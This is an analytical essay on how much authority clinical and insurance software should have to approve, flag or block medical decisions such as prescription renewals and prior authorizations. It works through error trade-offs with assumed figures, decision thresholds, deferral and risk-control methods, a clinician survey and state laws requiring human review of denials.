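# Should clinical AI be allowed to approve, flag or block? Asymmetric authority in the oversight of medical decisions

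## Approving, flagging and blocking in clinical care

Hospitals, clinics and insurers use software to check medical decisions. Some systems screen drug orders for dangerous combinations, while others read scans, release laboratory results, answer requests for repeat prescriptions or review claims for payment. Whoever installs such a system must decide whether it may, on its own, approve an action, flag it for a human, or block it. An institution can grant one of these powers while withholding another. A system has *asymmetric authority* when it may take one kind of decision alone, such as approving, but not the opposite kind, such as refusing.

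### One renewal under three designs

Suppose a man of 58 takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks through his clinic's website for another three months' supply. He takes one tablet a day and has five left. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, so clinicians order occasional blood tests. The clinic's software checks his record and finds either that everything is in order or that his last potassium result was high. We can then compare what happens when the same software makes the same finding from the same record but has different authority.

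In an *approve-or-escalate design*, the system may approve a request on its own but must pass every other case to a human. If the potassium is normal, the renewal goes to the pharmacy within seconds and no clinician sees it. If the potassium is high, the software cannot decline the request and must pass it to a clinician, a step known as *escalation*. The clinician then renews the drug, changes the dose, orders a new test or declines.

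In a *flag-only design*, the system can warn or advise, but a human makes every decision. Both versions of the request go to the clinician's inbox, one with a warning. The warning is a *soft stop* because the clinician can dismiss it and sign anyway.

In a *blocking design*, the system can stop an action, either permanently or until someone with authority overrides it. An *override* is a human decision to proceed despite the system's warning or block. A *hard stop* is an alert that prevents the action, or allows it only after a third party such as a pharmacist steps in. Under a blocking design, the clinician signs the renewal, the software detects the high potassium, and the prescription does not reach the pharmacy. When the potassium is normal, the software does nothing and the clinician's signature authorises the drug, so the power to block does not include the power to approve.

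The request can go wrong in two ways. A *wrong approval* lets through an action that someone should have stopped or changed, as when the man gets three more months of a drug that is raising his potassium. A *wrong refusal* stops or denies an action that should have gone ahead, as when he loses a drug he needs because of an out-of-date test result. Both terms describe what happens to the action, whoever made the mistake, so a wrong approval can come from faulty software or from a tired doctor who signs despite a correct warning.

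The designs differ in which of these errors the software can cause on its own. Approve-or-escalate software can cause a wrong approval alone, but a wrong refusal requires a clinician to decline or respond too slowly. Blocking software can cause a wrong refusal alone, but a wrong approval requires a clinician. Flag-only software can cause neither alone, though it can still do harm. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research groups that mix people and AI systems, separates formal authority from effective influence, because an actor who controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to make it. It also warns that a human checkpoint can become ceremonial under *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

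### Three meanings of "block"

People who argue about whether software should be able to block care often mean different things by "block". It can mean a final refusal, after which the patient has to appeal or try elsewhere. It can also mean a hold, in which the request waits until a human looks at it, or a delay, in which nobody refuses the request but the answer comes too late to be useful.

The distinction between final refusals and holds matters most for the approve-or-escalate design, which is promoted as never refusing. The software never issues a final refusal, but every escalation is a hold. If a clinician looks at the lisinopril request the next morning, the man loses nothing. If the request sits in a queue for nine days, he goes four days without his drug, even though no refusal appears in the log.

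American insurance rules already treat some delays like denials. States contract with managed-care plans to run much of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Federal rules list these plans' failure to provide services in a timely manner as an adverse determination, alongside outright denial. At Contra Costa Health Plan, a county insurer in California, a standard request counts as denied if it isn't decided within seven calendar days for Medicaid members or five business days for commercial members. In Massachusetts, the state's rule on appealable actions requires a plan that misses its deadline to send out a notice. For urgent requests, the National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization and Medicaid* (2025) describes a federal limit of 72 hours. States may let plans extend this by up to 14 days, but only with a justification, and the plan must then tell the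 patient the reason for the delay and how to appeal.

Partial approval raises a similar problem. Federal rules require Medicaid plans to notify the patient in writing when they deny a service or authorise less than the clinician requested in amount, duration or scope. By that standard, software that approves thirty tablets when the clinician requested ninety has refused part of the request.

These rules apply to insurers, not to a clinic's inbox, but the same reasoning holds. A designer who wants a system that cannot refuse has to set how long an escalated case may wait and what happens when the time runs out. A short bridging supply might be an acceptable default for lisinopril, but it would be a poor one for an opioid.

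### Four settings

The same drug can meet an automated check at four points, and "approve" and "block" mean something different at each.

When software checks a clinician's order, it provides a second check on a decision that a licensed professional has already made for a reason, and a block contradicts that decision. In some hospitals, a pharmacist used to do this second check. When software rules release a drug order without the pharmacist's review, which is called *autoverification*, the software's approval replaces a human check.

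Answering a patient's request is different because no clinician has reviewed it yet, and if the software approves it, perhaps none will. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI agents in cardiovascular medicine, puts patient education among the low-risk uses that may permit more autonomy, and medication adjustment among the high-risk uses where humans should keep the final decision. Renewing a prescription falls somewhere between the two, because it leaves the dose unchanged but commits the patient to three more months of treatment based on whatever is in the record.

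For a test, approval means releasing a laboratory result as reliable or clearing a scan as normal, rather than granting someone permission. The equivalent of refusal is withholding the result or sending the patient for another test. Autoverification is the usual term here too. A wrong approval by one system can lead another to wrongly refuse a request. For example, blood cells that burst in the sample tube give a falsely high potassium reading, and if laboratory software releases that reading, the renewal software will later escalate or block a safe request.

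*Prior authorization* is an insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. Insurers have little reason to demand it for a cheap generic like lisinopril, but they may for a newer brand-name pill. If the insurer refuses, the prescription is still valid, but the patient would have to pay the full price, and the insurer keeps the money. No party in the other three settings gains so directly from a wrong refusal, which is one reason the worse error may differ between settings.

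### Levels of automation

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before clinical AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) developed a ten-level scale for this in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Designers still cite the scale, and Shneiderman (2020) reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At Level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at Level 2, a narrowed set at Level 3 and a single suggestion at Level 4. At Level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at Level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At Levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the human afterwards. At Level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

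The step from Level 5 to Level 6 is probably the most consequential on the list, though it looks small, because it changes what happens when a clinician doesn't respond. If a clinician is on holiday and never opens the inbox, a renewal does not go through at Level 5 but does at Level 6.

Medicine has its own version in the American Medical Association's (AMA) *CPT Appendix S*, which sorts AI-enabled services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, with three levels inside the autonomous class. The AMA maintains the codes American doctors use to bill for services, and the panel in charge of those codes revised the definitions of these classes in May 2026. The classification is used in practice. Only one AI-classified code existed in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43 under the taxonomy, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.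 The taxonomy's autonomous levels correspond fairly well to the middle of the older scale.

| If the clinician does nothing | Sheridan and Verplank | AMA, autonomous class | The lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action does not happen | Level 5 | Level I | A draft waits in the inbox |
| The action happens once the time for a veto has passed | Level 6 | Level II | The draft goes to the pharmacy at the end of the day |
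| The action is already under way | Level 7 | Level III | The pharmacy has the prescription; the clinician can still cancel it |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The renewal software might gather and analyse the record without help but play no part in choosing the action. This is an improvement because two systems that both "leave the decision to the doctor" can differ enormously in how much of the doctor's information they have gathered and analysed.

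### Staged authority

Recent proposals for clinical AI would move a system up through the levels as evidence about it accumulates. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, call this graduated authority or staged autonomy, and they hold that a system must never receive autonomy before it has earned it. At their Level 1, the system monitors and alerts without acting. Once there is some evidence that it is reliable, it moves to Level 2, where it can propose wording, highlight mismatches and rank cases for escalation, and a human reviews all its output. At Level 3, it can participate directly, to a limited extent, in clearly defined uses under continuing supervision.

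The article also lists quantities to track as a system moves up the ladder, including the share of outputs that a human reviewer modifies, the share of escalations that needed a higher tier of review, and the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. It offers these as a conceptual framework for later testing and sets no thresholds, so a clinic that adopted the ladder would have to set its own for each rung.

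*ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for coordination work such as finding patients a place in a nursing facility, adds a way to reduce the software's autonomy. At the lowest level, a shadow mode, the software drafts actions but does not carry them out. The highest level covers only low-risk administrative tasks. If monitoring detects near misses, slow responses, fairness breaches or odd patterns of agreement, a "circuit breaker" automatically lowers the level and sends the remaining work to people.

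Staging is a sensible way to decide when a system should get more authority, but it is less helpful for deciding which authority to give it. Sending a renewal and cancelling one would both count as limited direct participation, yet evidence that software can do the first well may be very weak evidence that it can do the second. Suppose the lisinopril software runs in shadow mode on 1,000 requests. It approves 900, and clinicians agree with 891 of those. It refuses 100, and clinicians agree with 60. Overall agreement is 95.1%, and the share of outputs that reviewers would change is a reassuring 4.9%, but clinicians would reverse 40% of the refusals. These figures make a decent case for letting the software approve alone and no case for letting it refuse alone, a difference that the pooled measures hide. Zabolotnii and colleagues say that errors differ in weight and want extra verification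 for clinically critical findings, but their levels don't record those differences.

### Why one scale is not enough

A flag-only system can neither approve nor stop anything on its own. An approve-or-escalate system can approve, a blocking system can stop, and a system with full authority can do both. Flag-only systems therefore have the least power and full-authority systems the most, but approve-or-escalate and blocking systems can't be ranked against each other, because neither has the other's power. A scale from low to high must put one above the other or give them the same number, so a reader can't tell from the number whether the software can send a prescription or stop it.

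The approve-or-escalate system doesn't fit any single one of the ten levels. With a normal potassium result it acts at Level 7 or higher, but with a high one it drops to Level 4 at most, a suggestion. An average of 5 or 6 would mean that it asks for consent or allows time for a veto, and it does neither. The newer clinical scales have the same problem. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, clinicians check outputs before any clinical action at the middle of three levels, while agents at the top level run whole workflows and escalate exceptions. Renewal software that approves some requests alone and escalates the rest fits the top description fairly well, so it would be labelled "fully autonomous" even though it cannot refuse a single patient. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* marks Level 3 as the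 point where AI may first act on the clinical environment and not just inform it, but this doesn't specify what kind of action the AI may take.

The existing refinements do not fix this either. Parasuraman and colleagues divide automation into four stages, but approval and refusal fall in the same stage, as two possible results of choosing an action. Shneiderman rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He calls the one-dimensional list "mind-limiting" and replaces it with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a system can score high on both. But the renewal software automates nearly all of approval and leaves refusal entirely to humans. A single point on Shneiderman's plane hides that difference as much as a single number does.

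Autonomy scales can still work if a clinic uses more than one. *ClinGuard* grants autonomy separately for each type of task, so a clinic could treat "renew" and "decline to renew" as two tasks, giving the software high autonomy for the first and the lowest level for the second. The clinic would then be keeping a list of permissions, which is where *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* starts. It treats authority as specific to an action, so an organisation can give an actor any combination of permissions to recommend, execute, approve, stop or escalate. The lisinopril software would have permission to approve and escalate, but not to stop. Its escalations would also need a time limit, because the man with five tablets could run out while waiting.

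## How each design divides errors between machine and human

Permissions determine which mistakes the software and the clinician can each make, but how many they make also depends on how well each performs.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 renewal requests, of which 500 are bad, meaning they should be refused, and 9,500 are good. The software marks 450 of the bad requests and 1,900 of the good ones as suspect. It clears the other 7,650, including 50 bad ones. All these numbers are assumed, not taken from a study, and a clinic with different numbers could reach a different conclusion.

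The clinician who reviews requests makes mistakes too. Assume that among the suspect requests, she catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones. Among requests the software has cleared, assume she checks less carefully, so she catches only 30% of the bad ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones. These rates are guesses, and real reviewers vary a good deal.

Under an approve-or-escalate design, the 7,650 cleared requests go straight to the pharmacy, including 50 bad ones that no human sees. The clinician reviews the 2,350 suspect requests. She catches 360 of the 450 bad ones and approves the other 90, and she refuses 95 of the 1,900 good ones. That makes 140 wrong approvals and 95 wrong refusals.

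Under a flag-only design, she makes the same mistakes on the suspect requests but also reads the cleared ones. She catches 15 of the 50 bad requests among the cleared ones and approves the other 35, which brings total wrong approvals to 125. She also refuses 76 of the 7,600 good ones, which brings total wrong refusals to 171.

A system with full authority approves or refuses every case without human review. It makes 50 wrong approvals and 1,900 wrong refusals. If one in ten of the wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, 1,710 wrong refusals remain.

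| Design (all figures assumed) | Wrong approvals | Wrong approvals no human saw | Wrong refusals | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-or-escalate | 140 | 50 | 95 | 2,350 |
| Flag-only | 125 | 0 | 171 | 10,000 |
| Full authority | 50 | 50 | 1,900 (1,710 after appeals) | 0 |

In a blocking design with no override, the clinician decides only the requests that the software lets through. This design would have the fewest wrong approvals (35) and the most wrong refusals (1,976).

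Flag-only requires 7,650 more reviews than approve-or-escalate. These catch 15 more bad requests, or one for every 510 reviews, and produce 76 more wrong refusals. Even if the extra reviews took no time, a clinic with these numbers should prefer flag-only only if a wrong approval did more than five times the harm of a wrong refusal. More careful reading wouldn't obviously improve the design either. If the clinician treated cleared requests exactly as she treats suspect ones, wrong approvals would fall to 100 but wrong refusals would rise to 475.

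Under approve-or-escalate, the clinician makes 90 of the 140 wrong approvals, and the software makes the other 50, which no human sees. Raising the clinician's catch rate on suspect requests from 80% to 90% would prevent 45 wrong approvals, nearly as many as perfecting the software's clearances.

Escalation also changes the mix of requests the clinician reviews. Bad requests make up 5% of everything the clinic receives, but 19% of what the software escalates (450 of 2,350) and only about 0.65% of what it clears. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, a 2026 method for medical AI models, starts from the same observation that hard cases are overrepresented among those a model defers. A clinician's error rate on her ordinary inbox may therefore be a poor guide to her error rate on escalated requests.

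Still, 81% of the suspect requests are good, so most of the warnings in this example are false alarms. This matters especially for flag-only designs. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on AI models that answer questions about medical images, recommends that an advisory system make suggestions only when its confidence is reasonably high, because a clinician has to verify every suggestion and may be biased by a confident wrong one.

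### The decision rule

The example treats every suspect request alike. A better system would estimate the chance *p* that each request is bad, then choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. Let *A* be the harm of a wrong approval, *R* the harm of a wrong refusal and *c* the cost of one review. Let *m* be the share of bad requests that the reviewer misses and *w* the share of good requests that she wrongly refuses.

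| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Approve | *p* × *A* |
| Refuse | (1 − *p*) × *R* |
| Escalate | *c* + *p* × *m* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *R* |

Comparing the rows gives two thresholds. Approving has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below (*c* + *wR*) / ((1 − *m*)*A* + *wR*), and refusing does when *p* is above ((1 − *w*)*R* − *c*) / (*mA* + (1 − *w*)*R*). Between the two, the system should escalate. If reviews are too burdensome or too inaccurate, the gap closes and escalation is never worthwhile.

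Assume a penalty of 1 for a wrong refusal, 5 for a wrong approval and 0.05 for a review, and keep the reviewer's 20% miss rate and 5% wrong-refusal rate. The system should then approve a request if the probability that it should be refused is below 2.5%, refuse it if that probability is above 46%, and escalate it in between. The cleared requests average 0.65% and the suspect ones 19%, so approving the first group and escalating the second is about right.

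Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces it to a 1980 model by Pauker and colleagues, in which a doctor rules out a disease when its probability is low, treats when it is high and investigates when it is in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the equations for tuberculosis. These equations match those above, apart from the review cost, if "bad request" replaces "disease", "refuse" replaces "treat" and the human reviewer replaces the diagnostic test.

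Their review also suggests that harms are hard to weigh correctly. Calculations based on estimated harms suggest that doctors should start treating tuberculosis when its probability reaches around 2–3%, yet most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. Doctors' estimates of the individual probabilities were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to come from how they combine and weigh them. One explanation from de Rooij and colleagues is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating.

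The right threshold also varies between patients. In a South African study, clinicians' decisions on hypothetical hospitalized HIV patients with possible tuberculosis implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% for unstable patients and 79.6% for stable ones. Renewal software with a single cutoff would not account for such differences.

### What taking away refusal can achieve

Removing the option to refuse cannot help a decision-maker whose probabilities and losses are right, because they already choose whichever of the three options has the lowest expected loss. The removal affects only the cases where refusing was the best choice, and those now go to an option with a higher expected loss. For example, if a request has a 90% chance of being bad, the expected loss under the assumed values is 0.10 for refusing it and 0.955 for escalating it, mostly because the reviewer may wrongly approve it.

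This counts against the approve-or-escalate design, which removes the software's option to refuse. The 1,900 wrong refusals in the worked example arise because the system refuses a whole pile of requests of which only 19% are bad, when the threshold for refusing is 46%. A system with accurate probabilities could keep the power to refuse and use it only on the few requests above that threshold, so the example doesn't show that software should never be allowed to refuse.

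The decision rule depends on the probabilities being right, the harm assigned to each kind of error being right, and nothing mattering besides expected harm. The case for asymmetric authority must therefore rest on at least one of these assumptions being false.

The model's probabilities may be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if, among the requests it rates as 90% likely to be bad, about 90% really are bad. If only 30% are, refusing has an expected loss of 0.70 and escalating 0.385, so a ban on refusing helps. But miscalibration can also lead to bad approvals. If a request has a 10% chance of being bad and the model estimates 1%, the system approves it at an expected loss of 0.50, when escalating would have reduced that to 0.195. Miscalibration therefore favours asymmetric authority only where the model's high estimates are less reliable than its low ones. That seems plausible where bad requests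 are rare, since developers have fewer high-risk cases to check the model against, but a clinic should test it before relying on it.

The weights given to each kind of error may also be wrong, because the party that sets them has a stake in the outcome. If an insurer counts a wrong refusal at a tenth of its true harm, the threshold for refusing falls from 46% to about 4%, and its software will refuse nearly every request even when only 19% are bad. Better calibration won't fix this, because the software's probabilities could already be perfect. Removing the software's power to refuse does address it, because the insurer must then pay a person to review the request. A company that earns money on each prescription has the opposite incentive, so the concern there is the software's power to approve.

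The remaining argument rests on a duty to the person refused. The table above assigns no penalty to a correct refusal, but many people would say that a patient who is denied a drug is owed a reason, or a human who will answer for the decision, even when the decision is right. Someone who holds this view can add a penalty for every refusal that a machine makes alone, which raises the threshold, or prohibit such refusals outright. Neither option depends on the software's accuracy, so this argument would still hold if improvements to the software weakened the argument from miscalibration.

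### How software sets its thresholds

The decision rule needs probabilities and costs that a clinic rarely has in usable form. Researchers have developed several methods for setting thresholds from data, with different guarantees.

In *selective prediction*, a model answers when it is confident enough and abstains otherwise. Chow's classic 1970 rule is to abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. That second loss is often difficult to set, so an operator may prefer to cap the error rate among answered cases and answer as many as possible, or to fix the share of cases answered and minimise the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three problems have the same kind of optimal strategy, which is a single threshold on expected loss with a random choice for cases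 that fall exactly on it. A clinic can therefore start from whichever number it finds easiest to justify. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a clinic has only estimates.

An approve-or-escalate system is a selective predictor that can only answer "approve". In the worked example, it approves 76.5% of requests, and 0.65% of those approvals are wrong.

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for abstaining, however good or bad the human is at a given case. *Learning to defer* replaces this penalty with a model of the human. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a second function that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. If all errors count equally, the best policy is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. On the assumed numbers, the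 clinician is right on about 92% of the suspect requests, while software that approved them all would be right on about 81%. On the cleared requests, she is right 98.5% of the time and the software 99.3%. The policy would therefore send her only the suspect requests.

Training the classifier and the deferral function together matters when the classifier has limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients, in which the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained with the deferral function, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. Comparing confidence scores after the classifier has been trained alone would not produce this division.

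Their method is guaranteed to be *consistent*, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training leads to the best deferral policy. This guarantee does not cap errors in an actual clinic. The method also needs a sample of the expert's past decisions, and most versions assume that the expert's reliability stays fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study in which radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly read as healthy, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's method uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to defer, and it beat standard learning to defer on three tasks with simulated experts. In a real clinic that record would be incomplete, because the system learns whether the expert was right only on cases that it deferred and someone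 later checked.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) does provide a cap. The method starts with a tolerated average loss and a calibration set of cases with known answers. It uses the least cautious threshold that keeps the average loss on those cases within the limit, after adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. Suppose a clinic wants the software to wrongly approve at most 0.5% of all requests, and it has 999 calibration cases. The threshold may let through at most four bad requests, because the imaginary case brings the total to five in 1,000. The expected loss on the next case is then within the limit, whatever model produced the scores.

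The guarantee requires new requests to resemble the calibration cases, in the sense that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The more the clinic's patients change, the looser the bound becomes. The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. Wrong approvals by the software meet this second condition, because a more cautious rule approves fewer requests. But the combined errors of software and clinician can rise. Sending the clinician the 7,650 cleared requests prevents 15 wrong approvals and adds 76 wrong refusals. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the second condition fails, the procedure can miss its target by almost any amount. A clinic can therefore use the procedure to cap the software's wrong approvals, but it can't assume that the cap covers the errors of the whole system.

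*Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) is a clinical example of this one-sided design, applying conformal risk control to the checking of radiotherapy plans. A loss occurs when the software predicts that a plan will clear a 95% quality threshold and the plan falls short, so the procedure limits wrong approvals but not wrong refusals.

A cap on errors across all requests can also hide a high error rate among the approved ones. In the worked example, the 50 wrong approvals are 0.5% of all requests and 0.65% of the software's approvals. If the software had approved only 1,000 requests and 50 of those were wrong, the overall rate would still be 0.5%, but 5% of its approvals would be wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer a separate guarantee for each measure. They recommend the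 overall measure for an operator with a fixed risk budget, and the approvals-only measure for one who wants the machine to handle only low-risk cases. A clinic that lets software approve prescriptions alone presumably wants the approvals-only measure.

The Zitnik Lab method controls the per-decision error rate. In one test on medical data, a model predicted from tissue slides whether brain tumours carried a particular mutation, with a limit of 5% errors among the positive calls it acted on. The error rate was 4.6% with this method and 9.6% with standard conformal prediction. For the patients it defers, the method gives the clinician a set of possible diagnoses, calibrated on other deferred cases so that the set contains the right diagnosis at a chosen rate.

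A system can meet an error cap by approving almost nothing. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify three things together: the error rate among accepted cases, the share of cases the system accepts, and whether the benefit outweighs the burden of deferring the rest. They tested the certificate only on general image benchmarks, where it gave large gains on some and none on another, so its value for tasks such as prescription renewal is unknown.

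Many clinical proposals are much less formal. *ClinGuard*, for instance, uses a confidence cutoff of 0.9 as a conservative default, which staff tune for each task in shadow mode. This is a workable start, but it carries no guarantee, and the number implies a judgement about harm. If a clinic used 0.9 as its cutoff for approving renewals, the software could approve a request with up to a 10% chance of being bad. With the other assumptions unchanged, that cutoff would be right only if a wrong approval did about 1.2 times the harm of a wrong refusal.

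### Calibrated confidence for each prescription

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system should not prescribe autonomously unless it attaches calibrated confidence to every decision and halts when that confidence is low. Regulatory guidelines mostly call for a model's average performance at clearance, which is weak evidence about whether any particular prescription is right. No clinician reviews an autonomous decision before it takes effect, so the model's confidence determines whether a clinician ever sees it.

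They also want the system to distinguish two reasons for low confidence. One is that several drugs are defensible and the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. The other is that the training data contained few patients like this one, which makes the confidence estimate itself unreliable. Finally, they require a traceable record of the reasoning behind each decision. They accept that such a system would look more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous prescriber, which is what they intend.

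The validation was a survey of 136 American clinicians with prescribing authority. Of these, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism that sends low-confidence cases to a clinician. On a five-point scale where 3 meant "about as safe as an agent with no escalation", they rated an agent with calibrated escalation 3.71 and one with uncalibrated escalation 2.06. When the evidence favoured no single drug, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options. When the patient was unlike those in the training data, 36.9% wanted that summary and 46.9% wanted only the clinical data, with no recommendation.

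This is evidence about what clinicians would accept, but fairly weak evidence about what is safe. LaRocco and colleagues tested no prescribing system, and most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system. The 67.4% is also hard to interpret, because a clinician who opposes all AI prescribing could give the same answer. Many probably did, because support for prescribing without clinician sign-off peaked at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions, and was at or below 5% for every new prescription and every high-risk refill. The score of 2.06 means that respondents thought uncalibrated escalation less safe than no escalation, which is odd because an agent that sends some cases to a human roughly at random should still catch a few errors. They may have been reacting to the word "uncalibrated", or worrying that a bad safeguard creates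 false confidence.

LaRocco and colleagues consider the objection that calibration may be unstable in real clinics, where different kinds of uncertainty mix, and that a narrow scope and conservative design might protect patients better. They reply that the confidence signal needn't be perfect, but that a machine with the authority to prescribe must have some signal for each decision. The decision rule partly supports this reply, since the software can't identify which requests to escalate without a usable estimate of *p*. But a narrow scope can partly substitute for that estimate by excluding requests for which *p* is likely to be high.

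Calibration also doesn't determine where the threshold should go. Only 5.3% of the clinicians said the AI company should bear primary responsibility for setting it, while a combined 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or multi-stakeholder bodies. Their reluctance to choose the company makes sense even if its probabilities are excellent, because whoever sets the threshold also decides how many wrong refusals to accept to prevent one wrong approval.

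## The case for systems that can approve but not refuse

The approve-or-escalate design has become standard in American insurance review, perhaps because insurers gain directly from refusals. Doctors' associations and state legislators promote it, and many insurers say they already use it.

### The argument

Most requests for prior authorization are approved, so a clinician who reviews them all spends most of her time approving them. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford University policy brief, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes clear approvals well suited to automation. Software can compare a request with the patient's record and the coverage rules, so the patient gets an answer sooner and medical reviewers have more time for complex cases. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, reports in *Automation in Medicaid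 Prior Authorization* (2026) that median approval times are as short as 29 seconds in some cases, although this figure comes from UnitedHealth Group, an insurer with an interest in the technology.

An approval gives the patient and the doctor what they asked for, so the duty to give reasons and name someone accountable for them arises mainly with refusals. Tina Orwall, the state senator who sponsored Washington's law on AI in prior authorization, argued that only physicians should be able to deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The oath is weak evidence of how an insurer's doctors behave. But unlike software, a doctor can lose her licence and take a phone call from a colleague who disputes the refusal.

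The argument from incentives seems stronger. An insurer that must pay a clinician to decide each refusal can still refuse whatever it likes, but each refusal adds to its costs.

Evidence that automation raises denials is suggestive at best. A Senate investigation found that one insurer's denial rate for post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 while the insurer was introducing automation. The insurer sold Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance programme for older Americans. This timing doesn't show that automation caused the rise, and MACPAC reports that no study has compared denial rates with and without automation.

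Supporters also point to the ways software goes wrong. *SB 1120* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the privacy group Oakland Privacy, which listed data-entry errors, badly weighted factors, outdated medical research and inherited bias. Mello and colleagues add that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions may learn to treat wrongful denials as correct. Few patients appeal, but Medicare Advantage plans at least partly reversed nearly 82% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. People presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the error rate among all denials is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be small.

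These are good reasons to distrust the software, but most of them apply equally to approvals. An outdated rule can approve a useless scan as easily as it can deny a useful one, and nobody appeals an approval, so that mistake stays in the training data too. The incentive to refuse and the duty to explain a refusal are the main reasons to let software approve but not refuse.

Insurers' accounts of their own practice fit this design fairly well. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) cites a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey of 93 companies. Among those selling individual major medical cover, 68% said they used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12% said the same of denying them. MACPAC interviewed states and Medicaid plans, and those that used automation for decisions all said their tools either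 approve a request or refer it to a clinician. One state also let its system deny requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form, with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit. All this is self-reported, and insurers have little reason to volunteer that their software denies care.

### Four state laws

The asymmetry is older than AI. In California, a health plan's staff could already approve a request, but only a competent licensed clinician could deny or reduce one for lack of *medical necessity*, which means that the patient doesn't need the treatment, rather than that the policy doesn't cover it. The new laws largely extend this restriction to software. MACPAC counted six states that required human review of every adverse decision by December 2025, and more have added the requirement since.

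Under California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). The clinician who decides must review the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. A written denial to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

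California probably allows software to approve care alone, though the law is less clear on this point. The next sentence of SB 1120 reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval could count as one. But that sentence refers back to the older rule on denials. The original bill, summarised in LegiScan's *CA SB1120*, would also have required a physician to supervise AI tools that inform decisions to "approve, modify, or deny" requests. Legislators removed that clause because of concerns that it was ambiguous, according to a post on LexBlog. The state regulator's guidance, California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats the law's wording without settling the question.

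Washington's legislators avoided this problem. *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed with no votes against it, lets insurers use algorithms to "process and approve" requests, but only a licensed clinician may deny one for lack of medical necessity. Of the four laws, it sets out the approve-or-escalate design most plainly. It also gives insurers three calendar days, excluding holidays, to answer a standard electronic request and one day for an urgent one, so an escalated request can't lawfully wait indefinitely. The protection is weaker for reductions in care. AI may not be the "sole means" of modifying care, but the act requires a clinician's decision only for denials.

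Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the middle of 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using "independent medical judgment" and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source. The law does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". An earlier House version banned the use of AI for such denials and made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a request without reviewing it, but legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) nevertheless presents the law as banning AI from making the final decision. That fairly describes the law's effect, since software can't exercise a medical director's judgment, but the law also covers a director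 who copies a nurse's recommendation.

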